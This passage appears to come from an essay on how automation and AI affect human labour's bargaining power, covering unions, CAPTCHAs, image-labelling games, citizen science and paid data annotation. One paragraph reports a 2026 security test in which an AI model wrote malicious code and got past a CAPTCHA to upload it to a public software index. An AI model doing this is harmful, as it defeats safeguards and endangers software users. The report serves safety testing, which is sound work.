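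The institute doesn't expect replacements of that kind. In its view, the most optimistic forecast is that AI will add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, raising it from 1.5% to 2.5%. The United States had that rate for decades after the Second World War, when unemployment was lower than it has been since. The institute also cites Autor and Salomons, who found that when productivity rises in one industry, employment falls slightly there but grows by more in other industries.

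This is good evidence about machines that replace people at some tasks but leave them plenty of others. Workers who lost jobs in one industry could find them in another because employers there still needed people. If AI could do the work in those other industries too, this history would be weak evidence about AI's effects. The institute concedes that AI may be the technology that finally harms most workers, but says there is no evidence of this yet.

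Institutions can also directly slow the replacement of workers, as the dock contract does, or make it more expensive, as the writers' contract does. The institute praises the writers' terms as an example of what union representation can win for workers. But both unions already had leverage when they won these terms. A government could impose similar rules on behalf of workers without leverage if it had another reason to care about them.

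### Why the unaffected stay out

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, try to explain why people whose jobs are still safe mostly don't help those who are losing theirs. People with safe jobs would seem to have good reason to help, because a union of all workers could stop the whole economy, at least for now, while a union of writers can only stop scripts from being written.

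The model describes a series of battles between a pro-human movement, which wants to stop AI from replacing people, and a movement that opposes restrictions. Each movement has one or more parts, which fight one at a time. Suppose the opponents of restrictions have four times the pro-human movement's total strength but are split into ten parts. In the simplest version of the model, the pro-human movement wins 60% of the time if it is united, 39% if it is split into two parts, and about 0.1% if it is split into five.

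Uniting requires each member to give something up now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. Suppose the movement's two parts are considering merging, which would raise the chance of victory by 21 percentage points but require a sacrifice that each member values at 10. Merging is worth 21 to a member who values victory at 100, so they agree. Another member expects AI to reach their own job only in ten years and cares mainly about the present, so they value victory at 20. Merging is worth about 4 to them, and they refuse. People will also refuse if they underestimate the threat or think resistance is hopeless.

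Park and Tegmark use digital artists as their example. In 2022, image generators were impressive but flawed. Some artists wanted to fight them immediately, while others thought the danger was exaggerated. A year later, the images were much better and many artists had lost income. The paper illustrates this with a few social-media posts, which show that artists disagreed but not that a united campaign would have succeeded.

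The numbers also depend on the opponents being divided. AI companies compete for customers, but they can lobby together. If the opponents in the example were also united, a united pro-human movement would win only 20% of the time. On the other hand, the model makes uniting too easy in one respect. A merger happens only if every member agrees, so nobody can benefit without contributing, as people often do with a union they haven't joined.

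Some people also have a sensible reason not to join others in withholding their labor. Cheaper ports mean cheaper furniture, and a dockworker might enjoy a film that AI helped to write. Each group gains right away when AI replaces somebody else, and loses only when AI replaces its own members. By then, the groups already replaced may have little labor left to withhold in support.

Solidarity is easier inside a single union. The ILA's contract covers clerks as well as crane operators, and software could probably do much of the clerks' work now. The clerks have a ban on AI because the people who unload the ships walked out alongside them. The ban doesn't protect a clerk who does similar work in an insurance office.

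## CAPTCHAs and image-labelling games

Dockworkers have leverage because their employers can't replace them quickly. In the 2000s no machine could reliably replace the people who deciphered distorted words on web sign-up forms, yet they weren't paid for it. By 2008 people were doing this more than 100 million times a day.

### A test defined by what machines cannot do

The distorted word is a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites wanted the test because people were using programs to open thousands of email accounts and rig online polls. In a 1999 poll on the best graduate school in computer science, students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

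The theory comes from *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, which defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. Formally, at least a fraction *α* of people must pass with a probability above *β*, and any program that passes with a probability above *η* must give its author a way to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult to solve. The designers could not prove that no program could ever pass, because they regarded the human brain as a program that does.

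The researchers who coined the term CAPTCHA called the test a win-win because either it holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They did not expect it to hold for ever. They wrote that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, and they liked the idea that spammers might advance the field. A CAPTCHA therefore relies on a task that only humans can do, but it also gives people a reason to automate that task.

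In theory, a website can tell people from programs even if people are only slightly better at the test, because it can repeat the test. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with 1/(*β* − *η*)², where *β* − *η* is the gap between people's and programs' pass rates. If that gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, the website needs about 100 times as many rounds, which few people would complete to buy a concert ticket.

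### From distorted words to phone checks

The earliest CAPTCHAs date from 1997. By 2005 researchers had written programs that could read many common types of distorted text, in some cases more than 90% of the time. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (*reCAPTCHA*, 2008) count a CAPTCHA as broken if a program passes even 5% of the time, because the program can try again.

Their own system, reCAPTCHA, launched in May 2007 and took its words from scanned books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read. Each visitor saw two words. The system had the answer to one on file and used it to check that the visitor was human. If the visitor typed that word correctly, their reading of the other word counted as one vote. Readings from two text-recognition programs counted as half a vote each, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so agreement among three people, or between two people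 and one program, could settle a word.

In the first year, visitors solved 1.2 billion of these tests and deciphered 440 million words. In a sample of newspaper articles, the system got 99.1% of words right, about as many as professional typists, while standard software got 83.5%. People passed the test 96.1% of the time and took about 13 seconds. The programs that had beaten older tests failed this one every time.

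Programs became much better at solving text CAPTCHAs within a few years. An attack in December 2009 succeeded 18% of the time, and one published in June 2012 succeeded 82% of the time. By 2014, programs could read reCAPTCHA's text with 99.8% accuracy, according to *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023).

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and began using Street View photographs in it in 2012. The version it launched in 2014 asked visitors to tick a box while software scored their behaviour in the background, using data such as cookies and browsing history. Visitors with a suspicious score then had to pick out, say, all the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. Later versions dropped the box and gave the website only a score.

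Researchers beat all of these. The attack figures from 2016 onwards are ones that Searles and colleagues collected.

| Test | Launch | First strong machine attack | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted letters | 1997 | 2003–05: over 90% on some types | Scanned words |
| reCAPTCHA's scanned words | 2007 | 2012: 82% | Street View pictures |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | 2014 | 2016: 70.8% | Phone checks, which Google introduced in 2026 |
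| Background scoring with a tick box | 2014 | 2016: 100% | Scoring without a box |
| Background scoring without a box (version 3) | 2018 | 2019: 97% | Phone checks, as above |

These rates come from demonstrations, and Google often changed its tests within days of an attack, so they don't measure how many real spammers got through. Searles and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the 2014 version offers no real security. More than 13 million websites were still using reCAPTCHA in 2023, perhaps because even a weak test raises a spammer's costs. So people kept doing the task for years after machines had learned it.

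### Are people still better at it?

Whether people or programs do better on image CAPTCHAs depends on which people are tested. Searles and colleagues recorded how more than 3,600 people, mostly students at one Californian university, dealt with reCAPTCHA when they opened an account or recovered a password. The students passed 93% of the image tests and took 10.4 seconds on average, while a program from 2020 passed 85% and took 17.5 seconds. But in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), 1,000 paid online participants passed only 71–81% of the image tests and took 14 to 26 seconds, so the program was more accurate than they were and about as fast. On reCAPTCHA's tick box, the students took 1.85 seconds and passed 80% of the time, while a program from 2016 took 1.4 seconds and always passed.

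Researchers had built those programs for one kind of test. General-purpose AI agents, which look at a screen and click on it as a person would, started much further behind. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), the best agents trailed people by 53.3 percentage points across 20 types of puzzle. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, but only 62% on harder versions of five of the types. Four of the models read distorted text perfectly. The two studies used different puzzles, so some of the apparent progress may come from easier questions.

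Song and colleagues also ran eight of the types with an extra check on how the agent reached its answer, for example whether it dragged a slider in one continuous movement. Opus fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. In many of the failures, the agent presumably had the correct answer but entered it in an unnatural way.

Even stronger models have got stuck on CAPTCHAs. In a 2026 security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software index to upload malicious code. It wrote the code easily, but hundreds of pages of its 1,022-page transcript dealt with the CAPTCHA, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). It did eventually upload the code. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another AI system that overruled the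 correct answer a simple script had found in 0.006 seconds.

Such failures don't protect websites much, because an attacker can use a specialised program instead. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research on a program that passes 85.4% of tests across 16 types.

Google has begun to check what visitors have rather than what they can do. Qué!'s *Adiós a los semáforos* (2026) reports that scanning a code with a phone is replacing the traffic-light pictures, which AI had made useless. Holwerda (2026) explains in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services* that an Android phone must have Google's Play Services software to pass. Doctorow (2026) objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that this lets companies block people who use independent versions of Android. A spammer who buys enough approved phones might still pass the test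 that these people fail.

Google is also testing a check that films the visitor's hand making gestures such as a wave. Visitors who can't do it get the old picture and sound puzzles (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human*).

### The ESP Game

In 2003, software was even worse at identifying what was in a photograph than at reading distorted words. Paying people to label pictures was slow and expensive, so von Ahn and Dabbish turned the work into a game, which they put online that August and described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*.

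The ESP Game paired two strangers at random and showed them the same picture. They could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and they scored points when both had typed the same word. The rules never asked them to describe the picture, but it was the only thing they had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type something that was in it. If one player typed "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other typed "handbag" and "purse", the picture got the label "purse". The next pair to see it could not use that word, so they had to find a more specific one.

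This produced good labels without anyone having to check them. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people a set of pictures, each with six of its labels. The people said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the pictures, and that only 1.7% had nothing to do with them.

A pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label all 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. Their arithmetic is right, since 2,500 pairs would produce about 14 million labels a day, enough to give every image one label in just over 30 days. But their assumption about players was much too optimistic. By May 2008, nearly five years after its launch, the game had collected 36 million labels, which 5,000 constant players would have produced in under three days.

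Google licensed the game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, in August 2006. *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* points out that Google paid nothing per label. Within two months, each of the top five players had labelled more than 8,000 images.

Within a month of the launch, however, some players had found a way to play without looking at the picture. Google's version showed them their partner's guesses after each game, and they noticed people typing odd words such as "carcinoma" and "entrepreneurialism". They began typing these words too, for fun and for points. Agreement between strangers is good evidence that a label fits the picture only if the picture is all they share, and these players also knew the same odd words. Google had filtered out the words by February 2007.

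In 2009 Microsoft researchers showed a different weakness with a program that played the ESP Game without using the pictures. It predicted the next label from the words that were already off limits, so a computer could have guessed many of the labels people were adding.

Google closed Image Labeler in September 2011, which annoyed many players. In 2016 it reused the name for a service in which people check whether pictures are in the right category.

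### How the answers became training data

Von Ahn and Dabbish wanted the labels partly to train programs to label images by themselves. Their paper on the ESP Game calls such a program "a more important goal" than the game. An image-recognition program learns by predicting a label for a picture, comparing it with the human label and adjusting itself to reduce the error. After enough examples, it can label new pictures, but in 2003 there were too few labelled pictures for this to work well. In *Peekaboom*, von Ahn, Liu and Blum likewise hoped to train better vision software with the results of a sister game, in which players showed where an object was in a picture.

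Labelling one picture made it a little less likely that the next picture would need a person. Similarly, reCAPTCHA sent people only the words that software had failed to read, so any improvement in the software left them less work.

Human labels did help to close the gap, but it is hard to say how much these unpaid ones contributed, and it may have been only a little. Most of the ESP Game's data was never public, and in 2008 outside researchers could access only about 60,000 of the images. Much of the public research used labels that people were paid to make. In 2021 Google denied that reCAPTCHA's pictures had trained self-driving cars and said it had used them only to improve Google Maps.

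Machines can now supply some of the labels too. The solver in Schneier's post learns from a general AI model's answers, without human labels, and usually learns a new type of test after one or two examples. It also recovered each time in a simulated year when the website changed its pictures every month to defeat it.

### What could the solvers have asked for?

Searles and colleagues estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. They assume 100 million tests a day, a figure from 2010. At 9.8 seconds each, five years of the text version comes to 497 million hours. The later version averages only 3.53 seconds, because most people just tick the box, and nine years of that comes to 322 million hours. At $7.50 an hour, which they give as the American minimum wage, the total is worth $6.1 billion. (The federal minimum is actually $7.25, which would make it $5.9 billion.)

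They call this a lower bound because use of reCAPTCHA has probably grown since 2010. The timings could be too high or too low. The later figure comes from quick young students, and von Ahn and colleagues had measured 13 seconds for the text version. Ticking a box doesn't label anything, so not all of the 819 million hours produced useful data.

The paper values the labels at $8.75–32.3 billion each time Google sells the full set, based on Google's price of $35–129 per thousand. This overstates what the solvers could have claimed, because it counts every answer as a separate label, though reCAPTCHA used more than two answers for each word it deciphered, and it assumes that someone would buy 250 billion labels at the usual price.

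The $6.1 billion is very little per person. At the minimum wage, someone who solved one test a day would have earned about $4.40 a year, and hardly anyone would organise a boycott over that amount.

No single visitor could have held out for payment either. In the Nash formula, an employer pays a worker no more than a replacement would cost, and here the replacement was the next visitor, who would do the same work for nothing. A visitor who refused would have deprived Google of one vote on one word and gone without an email account or a concert ticket. Each vote mattered even less because the voting system was designed to give good results even when some people typed nonsense.

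Spammers who couldn't get a program past a CAPTCHA could hire people to solve it. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found services that charged as little as $1,000 per million. At ten seconds each, a worker would bring in 36 cents an hour, before the service took its cut. Machines still failed most of reCAPTCHA's tests then, but almost any literate person with an internet connection could pass them.

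The same work could have given people some leverage if fewer of them had done it. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that matching reCAPTCHA's output in 2008 would have taken more than 1,500 professional typists working full time. If those typists had shared an employer, they could have stopped the work by walking out, at least until the employer replaced them. Millions of strangers who each gave ten seconds had no practical way to do the same. In 2015 a woman in Massachusetts sued Google over the unpaid work, and a federal judge dismissed the case the following year.

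Websites had more bargaining power than their visitors. In April 2020 Cloudflare, which provides security for many sites, switched from reCAPTCHA to its competitor hCaptcha. Google had started charging for heavy use of reCAPTCHA, and Cloudflare also worried that Google might use the data for targeted advertising. Google responded publicly that it never used reCAPTCHA data for personalised ads. Cloudflare could move a lot of traffic to another provider with one decision, while visitors to the sites it protected were given hCaptcha's puzzles instead and still solved them without pay.

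## Citizen science after machine learning

Citizen scientists help researchers without pay because they enjoy it or care about the subject, and they can stop whenever they like, unlike people who must solve a CAPTCHA to get into a website. Some classify pictures, some solve puzzles, and others record what they see outdoors. Machines have taken over much more of the classifying and puzzle-solving than of the recording.

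### Classifying galaxies

By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies, and astronomers wanted to know which were spirals and which were smooth, rounded ellipticals. They usually relied on indirect signs such as colour, which can mislead because colour also depends on whether a galaxy is still forming stars. Looking at the pictures is more direct, but no team of astronomers could look at every one. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) compares two earlier samples of ellipticals. Of the galaxies that astronomers had picked out by eye, 18% showed signs of star formation, compared with 5% of those chosen using indirect signs.

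The founders of Galaxy Zoo therefore put the pictures online and asked the public to sort them. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a history of the project, they originally estimated that if 5,000 people each classified one galaxy a day, every galaxy would have five classifications within about three years. Within twelve hours of the launch, the site was receiving 20,000 classifications an hour, or as many every 15 minutes as the founders had expected in a day. By April 2008, more than 100,000 people had taken part, and the average galaxy had 38 classifications.

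Anyone who got more than 11 out of 15 test galaxies right could join. To combine the votes, Lintott and colleagues first counted everyone equally. They then gave more weight to people who tended to agree with the majority, recounted, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if 80% of the weighted vote agreed on its type, and the "superclean" one at 95%. The weighting overturned hardly any results, but it let about 15% more ellipticals into the catalogue. Weighting can't correct a mistake that most people make, so the team also checked the results against professional astronomers' classifications, which matched well.

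These votes were also good training data. In a second round, volunteers answered harder questions, such as how many spiral arms a galaxy has, and made over 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies, as Willett, Lintott and colleagues reported in *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013). From December 2013 to April 2014, the project held a contest to predict the volunteers' answers from the pictures alone. Dieleman, Willett and Dambre describe the winner, a neural network trained on 61,578 pictures, in *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (2015). On most questions, the network matched the volunteers' answer more than 99% of the time when they largely agreed.

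Machines matched the volunteers on the easy galaxies less than seven years after the launch. Nobody could tell from the contest whether the network was better than the volunteers, because the scoring counted any departure from their votes as an error. Dieleman and colleagues suggested using the network to filter large collections and sending the difficult pictures to experts.

Volunteers still classify many of the difficult pictures. Galaxy Zoo's own model, Zoobot, handles the simplest galaxies and learns from new votes as they arrive. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent round with 47,347 images. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671. The team then trained Zoobot on the results and used it alongside volunteers for the rest, so that each image needed fewer people and volunteers saw more of the hard ones. The team also found 51 new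 gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. Models often struggle with such objects because they have been trained on few examples.

The division of labour has gone much further with the European space telescope Euclid, which should eventually show detailed features in about 100 million galaxies. Having 40 people look at each one would take four billion classifications, four times as many as all the projects on Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, had collected by June 2026. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, asked 9,976 volunteers about 114,000 galaxies and showed most of them to only five people each. Zoobot used their answers to classify 378,000 galaxies. On galaxies where more than 80% of volunteers had agreed, the model was at least 95% accurate on every question.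 It was less reliable at predicting how volunteers would split on finer details. Its estimate of the share who would count two spiral arms was off by 17 percentage points on average.

Walmsley and colleagues argue that machine learning makes volunteers "even more vital", because one person's answer about one galaxy now improves the classification of all the others. This is complementarity if an extra hour of volunteering is worth more than before, which is probably true of the first few hours on a new telescope. But Zoobot had already learned from about 100 million earlier answers, and the team had to train only a thin final layer on Euclid's images. One month of volunteering was enough to produce a usable catalogue. Volunteers' past work has therefore reduced how much new work each survey needs, even if each new hour is worth more.

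People may not keep the work of finding rare objects for long either. Zoobot can already pick out groups of several merging galaxies, which volunteers were never asked to label, and astronomers have adapted it to look for gravitational lenses. Volunteers in turn have moved on to other rare objects. Spiers wrote in *Who's who in the Zoo* (October 2026) that volunteers were helping to build a first-of-its-kind catalogue of shell galaxies.

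AI has replaced volunteers on almost all of Euclid's galaxies, but volunteers still have plenty to do. Zooniverse passed one billion classifications in June 2026, from more than three million volunteers since 2007, according to its announcement, *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026). March and April 2026 each brought over 10 million classifications, which had happened only a handful of times before, as Daily Zooniverse reported in *10 million classifications for citizen science month* (2026). Earlier peaks came during major science events and COVID lockdowns.

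These totals also include projects on animals and old documents, and about two thirds of Zooniverse projects use no AI. The totals measure how much work people were willing to do, not how much researchers needed. Still, new telescopes keep supplying pictures. Galaxy Zoo is already developing projects for NASA's Roman telescope, according to Daily Zooniverse's *Roman is on its way. Zooniverse is getting ready* (2026).

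### Puzzles about proteins and atoms

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. In the 2000s the biochemist David Baker's laboratory used volunteers' home computers to predict these shapes. A screensaver showed the program's attempts, and some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better. Baker recalls in an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, that this led to Foldit, an online game in which players fold the protein by hand.

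In 2011, players of the protein-folding game Foldit modelled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for researchers to work out its structure, after more than a decade of failed attempts. In 2016, players competed against trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic programs to fit a protein's structure to X-ray measurements. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports that a team of Foldit players built the most accurate model once the organisers had left out the disordered parts.

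Players then designed proteins that don't exist in nature. They made more than ten million models, and the game's developers tested 146 of them in the laboratory. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that 56 of these, or 38%, folded properly. Researchers worked out the detailed structures of four, which all closely matched the players' designs. The developers had chosen the best designs to test, so a typical design would have succeeded much less often.

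AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, took over most of Foldit's original purpose at the start of the 2020s by accurately predicting protein structures from their amino-acid sequences. By then the game had shifted from prediction to design, as Baker explained in the 2020 interview. AI soon became useful for design as well. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a study in which using AlphaFold to filter designs for proteins that bind to a target raised the success rate between eightfold and thirtyfold.

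Foldit's players now do narrower jobs. In one series of puzzles, they correct published crystal structures, about 85% of which contain detectable errors. The players start from laboratory measurements, rather than from a sequence as AlphaFold does, and look for places where the published model fits the measurements badly. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, a 2025 paper on the series, reports that players have improved existing models and could do the same for structures from electron microscopes. Their corrections could also help train software to improve models, much as galaxy votes trained Zoobot.

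In another version of the game, Drugit, players design small molecules that might become drugs. They suggested several thousand over ten rounds, and researchers used software and a panel of experts to decide which to make. *Drugit* reports that one molecule bound to the target protein as the player had intended. This is a good result for an amateur, but one success doesn't show that players can find drugs faster than chemists or AI can.

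AI replaced most of the structure prediction that Foldit began with, so players moved to repair and small-molecule design. Foldit also has far fewer participants than Zooniverse. In 2020, Baker spoke of several hundred people playing at the same time.

Foldit players did have an advantage for a while. The evidence is much weaker for Quantum Moves, a game from the Danish project ScienceAtHome. Players use a beam of light to drag a simulated atom from one place to another as quickly as possible without making it slosh about. Good routes could help physicists build quantum computers. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) explains that the designers hoped players would combine mostly rational searching with occasional leaps of intuition. In 2016, Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that players had succeeded where purely numerical methods failed.

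The physicist Dries Sels disagreed. His paper *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017) showed that a simple program could find very good solutions in a few thousand attempts, while the best numerical method in the *Nature* paper had needed 740 million. The program starts with a random route and keeps making small changes that improve it. *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019) later found that this kind of program beat every player by a wide margin. This kind of program and a standard method that physicists already used both beat the algorithms that Sørensen's team had built from players' solutions. Sørensen and colleagues retracted the *Nature* paper in 2020.

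Ordinary optimisation could have done these players' job from the start, so AI didn't replace them. The mistake matters when dating the point at which machines caught up with people, because a task can seem to require humans when nobody has yet tried a good program. Sels also suggested that the game had been so convincing because players were remarkably good at it. The fastest possible route turned out to depend almost entirely on classical physics, of the kind people learn from carrying a full cup of coffee.

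### Recording birds, plants and insects

Birdwatchers and naturalists supply observations that wouldn't otherwise exist. They don't quite fit Quinn and Bederson's definition of human computation, since no system tells them where to go. On eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, people submit lists of the birds they saw on an outing. A complete checklist includes every species the person could identify, so it gives some evidence about which birds weren't there. eBird received more than 16 million complete checklists in 2025 and had reached a total of two billion bird observations by January 2026, according to Birding Wire (2026). Researchers use the data to map where species live and how common they are.

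Identifying a bird used to require years of practice. The Cornell Lab's free app Merlin can now do it from a photo, a recording or a few answers about size and colour. Participants in the Great Backyard Bird Count, a four-day event each February, submitted 655,549 Merlin identifications in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to the organisers' *2025 Final Results* (2025). In 2026 they submitted about 1.24 million. Between the two counts, the estimated number of participants rose from 838,000 to about 1.15 million. In India, Merlin submissions grew by 102% in 2026 while eBird use grew by only 3%, according to the *2026 Final Results* (2026).

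Automatic identification has probably increased participation by letting in people who couldn't identify common birds. The figures can't prove this, because publicity or a growing interest in birds might explain some of the rise. But the app clearly still needs people to carry the phones. Merlin can run on millions of phones at once, but it can detect birds only where someone has taken a phone.

iNaturalist covers plants, insects and most other visible life. A user uploads a photo, a vision model suggests what it shows, and other users confirm or correct the name. In October 2025 the site had about 400,000 active contributors a month and received over six million observations from them, according to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Participation in the City Nature Challenge, an annual contest between cities to record wildlife, rose from 83,500 people in 2024 to 103,000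 in 2025. City Nature Challenge (2025) also lists a sea slug that a participant in India rediscovered after 160 years.

The vision model does not yet do all of the identification. It needs about 100 photos to learn a species, and iNaturalist (2022) calculated that at least 65% of the species people had recorded were too rare to reach that number. A January 2026 update raised the number of species and other groups the model could identify from 111,435 to 112,613, according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). At one such update every month or two, adding another 240,000 would take between 17 and 34 years. A model that could learn a species from five photos would add them much sooner.

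Experts therefore still have plenty to identify, and every new observer gives them more. Some signs suggest that too few people are joining them. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a forum thread about a survey of iNaturalist's identifiers, one user noticed that about 230 of those surveyed had joined the site in each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Newer members may not have had time to make the roughly 2,000 identifications needed to be included. But iNaturalist has also started holding events to recruit identifiers, according to its January 2026 update. AI has shifted skilled identifiers towards rare species and correcting mistakes, while making it easier for beginners to add to the experts' workload.

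Sensors could eventually replace observers too. Birdbuddy, which sells bird feeders with cameras that recognise birds, says its feeders logged a quarter of a billion bird visits in 2025. That is an eighth of eBird's total from more than two decades, although the numbers aren't really comparable, because a feeder can log the same sparrow ten times in a morning and misses birds that don't come near it. People still have to buy the feeders and keep them full, but they no longer have to watch them.

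Scientists could place microphones and cameras in many more locations, but would have to install and maintain them. Volunteers bring their own phones, pay their own fares and can look under stones. People have kept this work partly because moving around a forest is still hard for machines, and partly because they do it for free. If volunteers asked to be paid, sensors would look much cheaper by comparison.

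### What volunteers can withhold

Because volunteers can leave, scientists have to keep the work interesting. Pearson and colleagues had about 350,000 suitable galaxies but cut the list to 47,347, mainly because most of the faint ones would have been featureless blobs. Walmsley and colleagues also avoided showing volunteers too many blobs in case they gave up. Volunteers therefore have some influence over what they look at, without having to make threats.

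Volunteers have occasionally won more than that. Galaxy Zoo usually gives each galaxy's coordinates so that keen volunteers can look it up in other surveys. Pearson's team could not do so at first because the coordinates were still private. After volunteers gave feedback, the astronomers who owned the data agreed to release the coordinates, a small concession of a kind that people solving CAPTCHAs never got.

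A walkout could also do damage even if few volunteers joined it, because a small group of enthusiasts provides most of the answers on Galaxy Zoo. In the first round, a typical volunteer classified about 30 galaxies, while a few classified more than 100,000 each. If the most active few hundred left together, they could seriously delay the training data for a new survey. Many of them already talk on the project's message boards, so they could organise more easily than millions of strangers typing out distorted words.

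It is less clear what volunteers might ask for. Zooniverse began consulting them about AI in 2025, after they had raised questions about ownership, agency and trust (*Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research*, 2025). More than 1,400 people answered a survey on the ethics of AI. Their main concern was that AI might harm the quality of the data, according to *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026). Many also wanted to choose whether to work on projects that use AI. Burgess and Blickhan do not mention pay among the main concerns, as one would expect with volunteers.

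The resulting rules, Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework*, mostly strengthen volunteers' right to leave. Researchers must explain how and why they use AI, so volunteers can decide whether to take part. Volunteers can object on the message boards, and some joined the workshops that shaped the rules. But the research team still writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. It must normally publish the data within two years of the project's launch, after which Zooniverse has little control over who uses it. Companies may then train commercial systems on the data unless the team has restricted the licence.

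A team can also change its plans. Zooniverse tells researchers that unanticipated uses of the data are "generally okay", provided they report any later use of AI on the project's results page. A volunteer who would have refused to train a model may find out afterwards that they helped to train one. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* points out that data is hard to trace or remove once a model has learned from it, so it may then be too late to withdraw. If every volunteer left Galaxy Zoo, astronomers would lose help with new and unusual galaxies but could still use Zoobot to classify the rest.

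## Paid data annotation from Mechanical Turk to expert graders

Data annotation is paid work labelling, writing or grading examples used to train or test AI. Many annotators need the money, so they can't quit as easily as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers. But AI companies are rich, badly want this work and have spent billions of dollars on it. No other work comes as close to testing whether people can win good terms by helping to improve AI.

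### A few cents a task

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to label data for its own store, then launched it in 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Customers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small jobs such as labelling a picture or transcribing a recording, and workers did them for a few cents each. Requesters paid only after accepting the work. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the company has not said how many were still active near the end of the service.

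Mechanical Turk's most influential product was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in the late 2000s. The team searched the web for pictures of, for example, a Burmese cat, and asked workers which results showed one. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for categories that were hard to tell apart. Almost 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million of the pictures had an error rate of about 15% in an annual image-recognition contest, against 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. The workers had been paid a few cents per task, long before anyone knew how valuable the labels would be.

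Hara, Adams and colleagues calculated workers' hourly earnings in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), using records of 3.8 million tasks from a browser plug-in that 2,676 workers had installed. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures count the time workers spent looking for tasks and doing work that requesters rejected. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more tasks.

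Requesters' power to set pay explains the low pay better than cheap automation does, since machines couldn't yet do most of these tasks. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates that when a requester cut the reward for a task by 10%, workers took the task up only about 1% more slowly. If workers respond that weakly, a requester would maximize profit by paying about an eleventh of what the work is worth (0.1/1.1, given an elasticity of 0.1). Some requesters paid more than that, but workers had little power to make the others do the same.

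### Language models against crowd workers

By 2023 a requester could often replace crowd workers with a language model. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at sorting tweets and news articles, for example by relevance to a political topic. Judged against the answers of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, even though the workers all had Amazon's "Master" qualification. It cost less than 0.3 cents per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' cost. Someone who can label 200 tweets an hour would have to work for under 60 cents an hour to match that price.

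The crowd did better in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired 415 workers to label 3,177 sentence segments from scientific papers as background, method, finding and so on. They tried two ways of presenting the task and eight ways of combining the votes. The best crowd result was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, so the workers still added useful information, but a requester satisfied with 83.6% didn't need to hire them.

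Both studies are out of date because AI companies have since replaced the models several times. By late 2025, companies were paying people with advanced degrees to find questions that the newest models got wrong, and some of those people could hardly find any.

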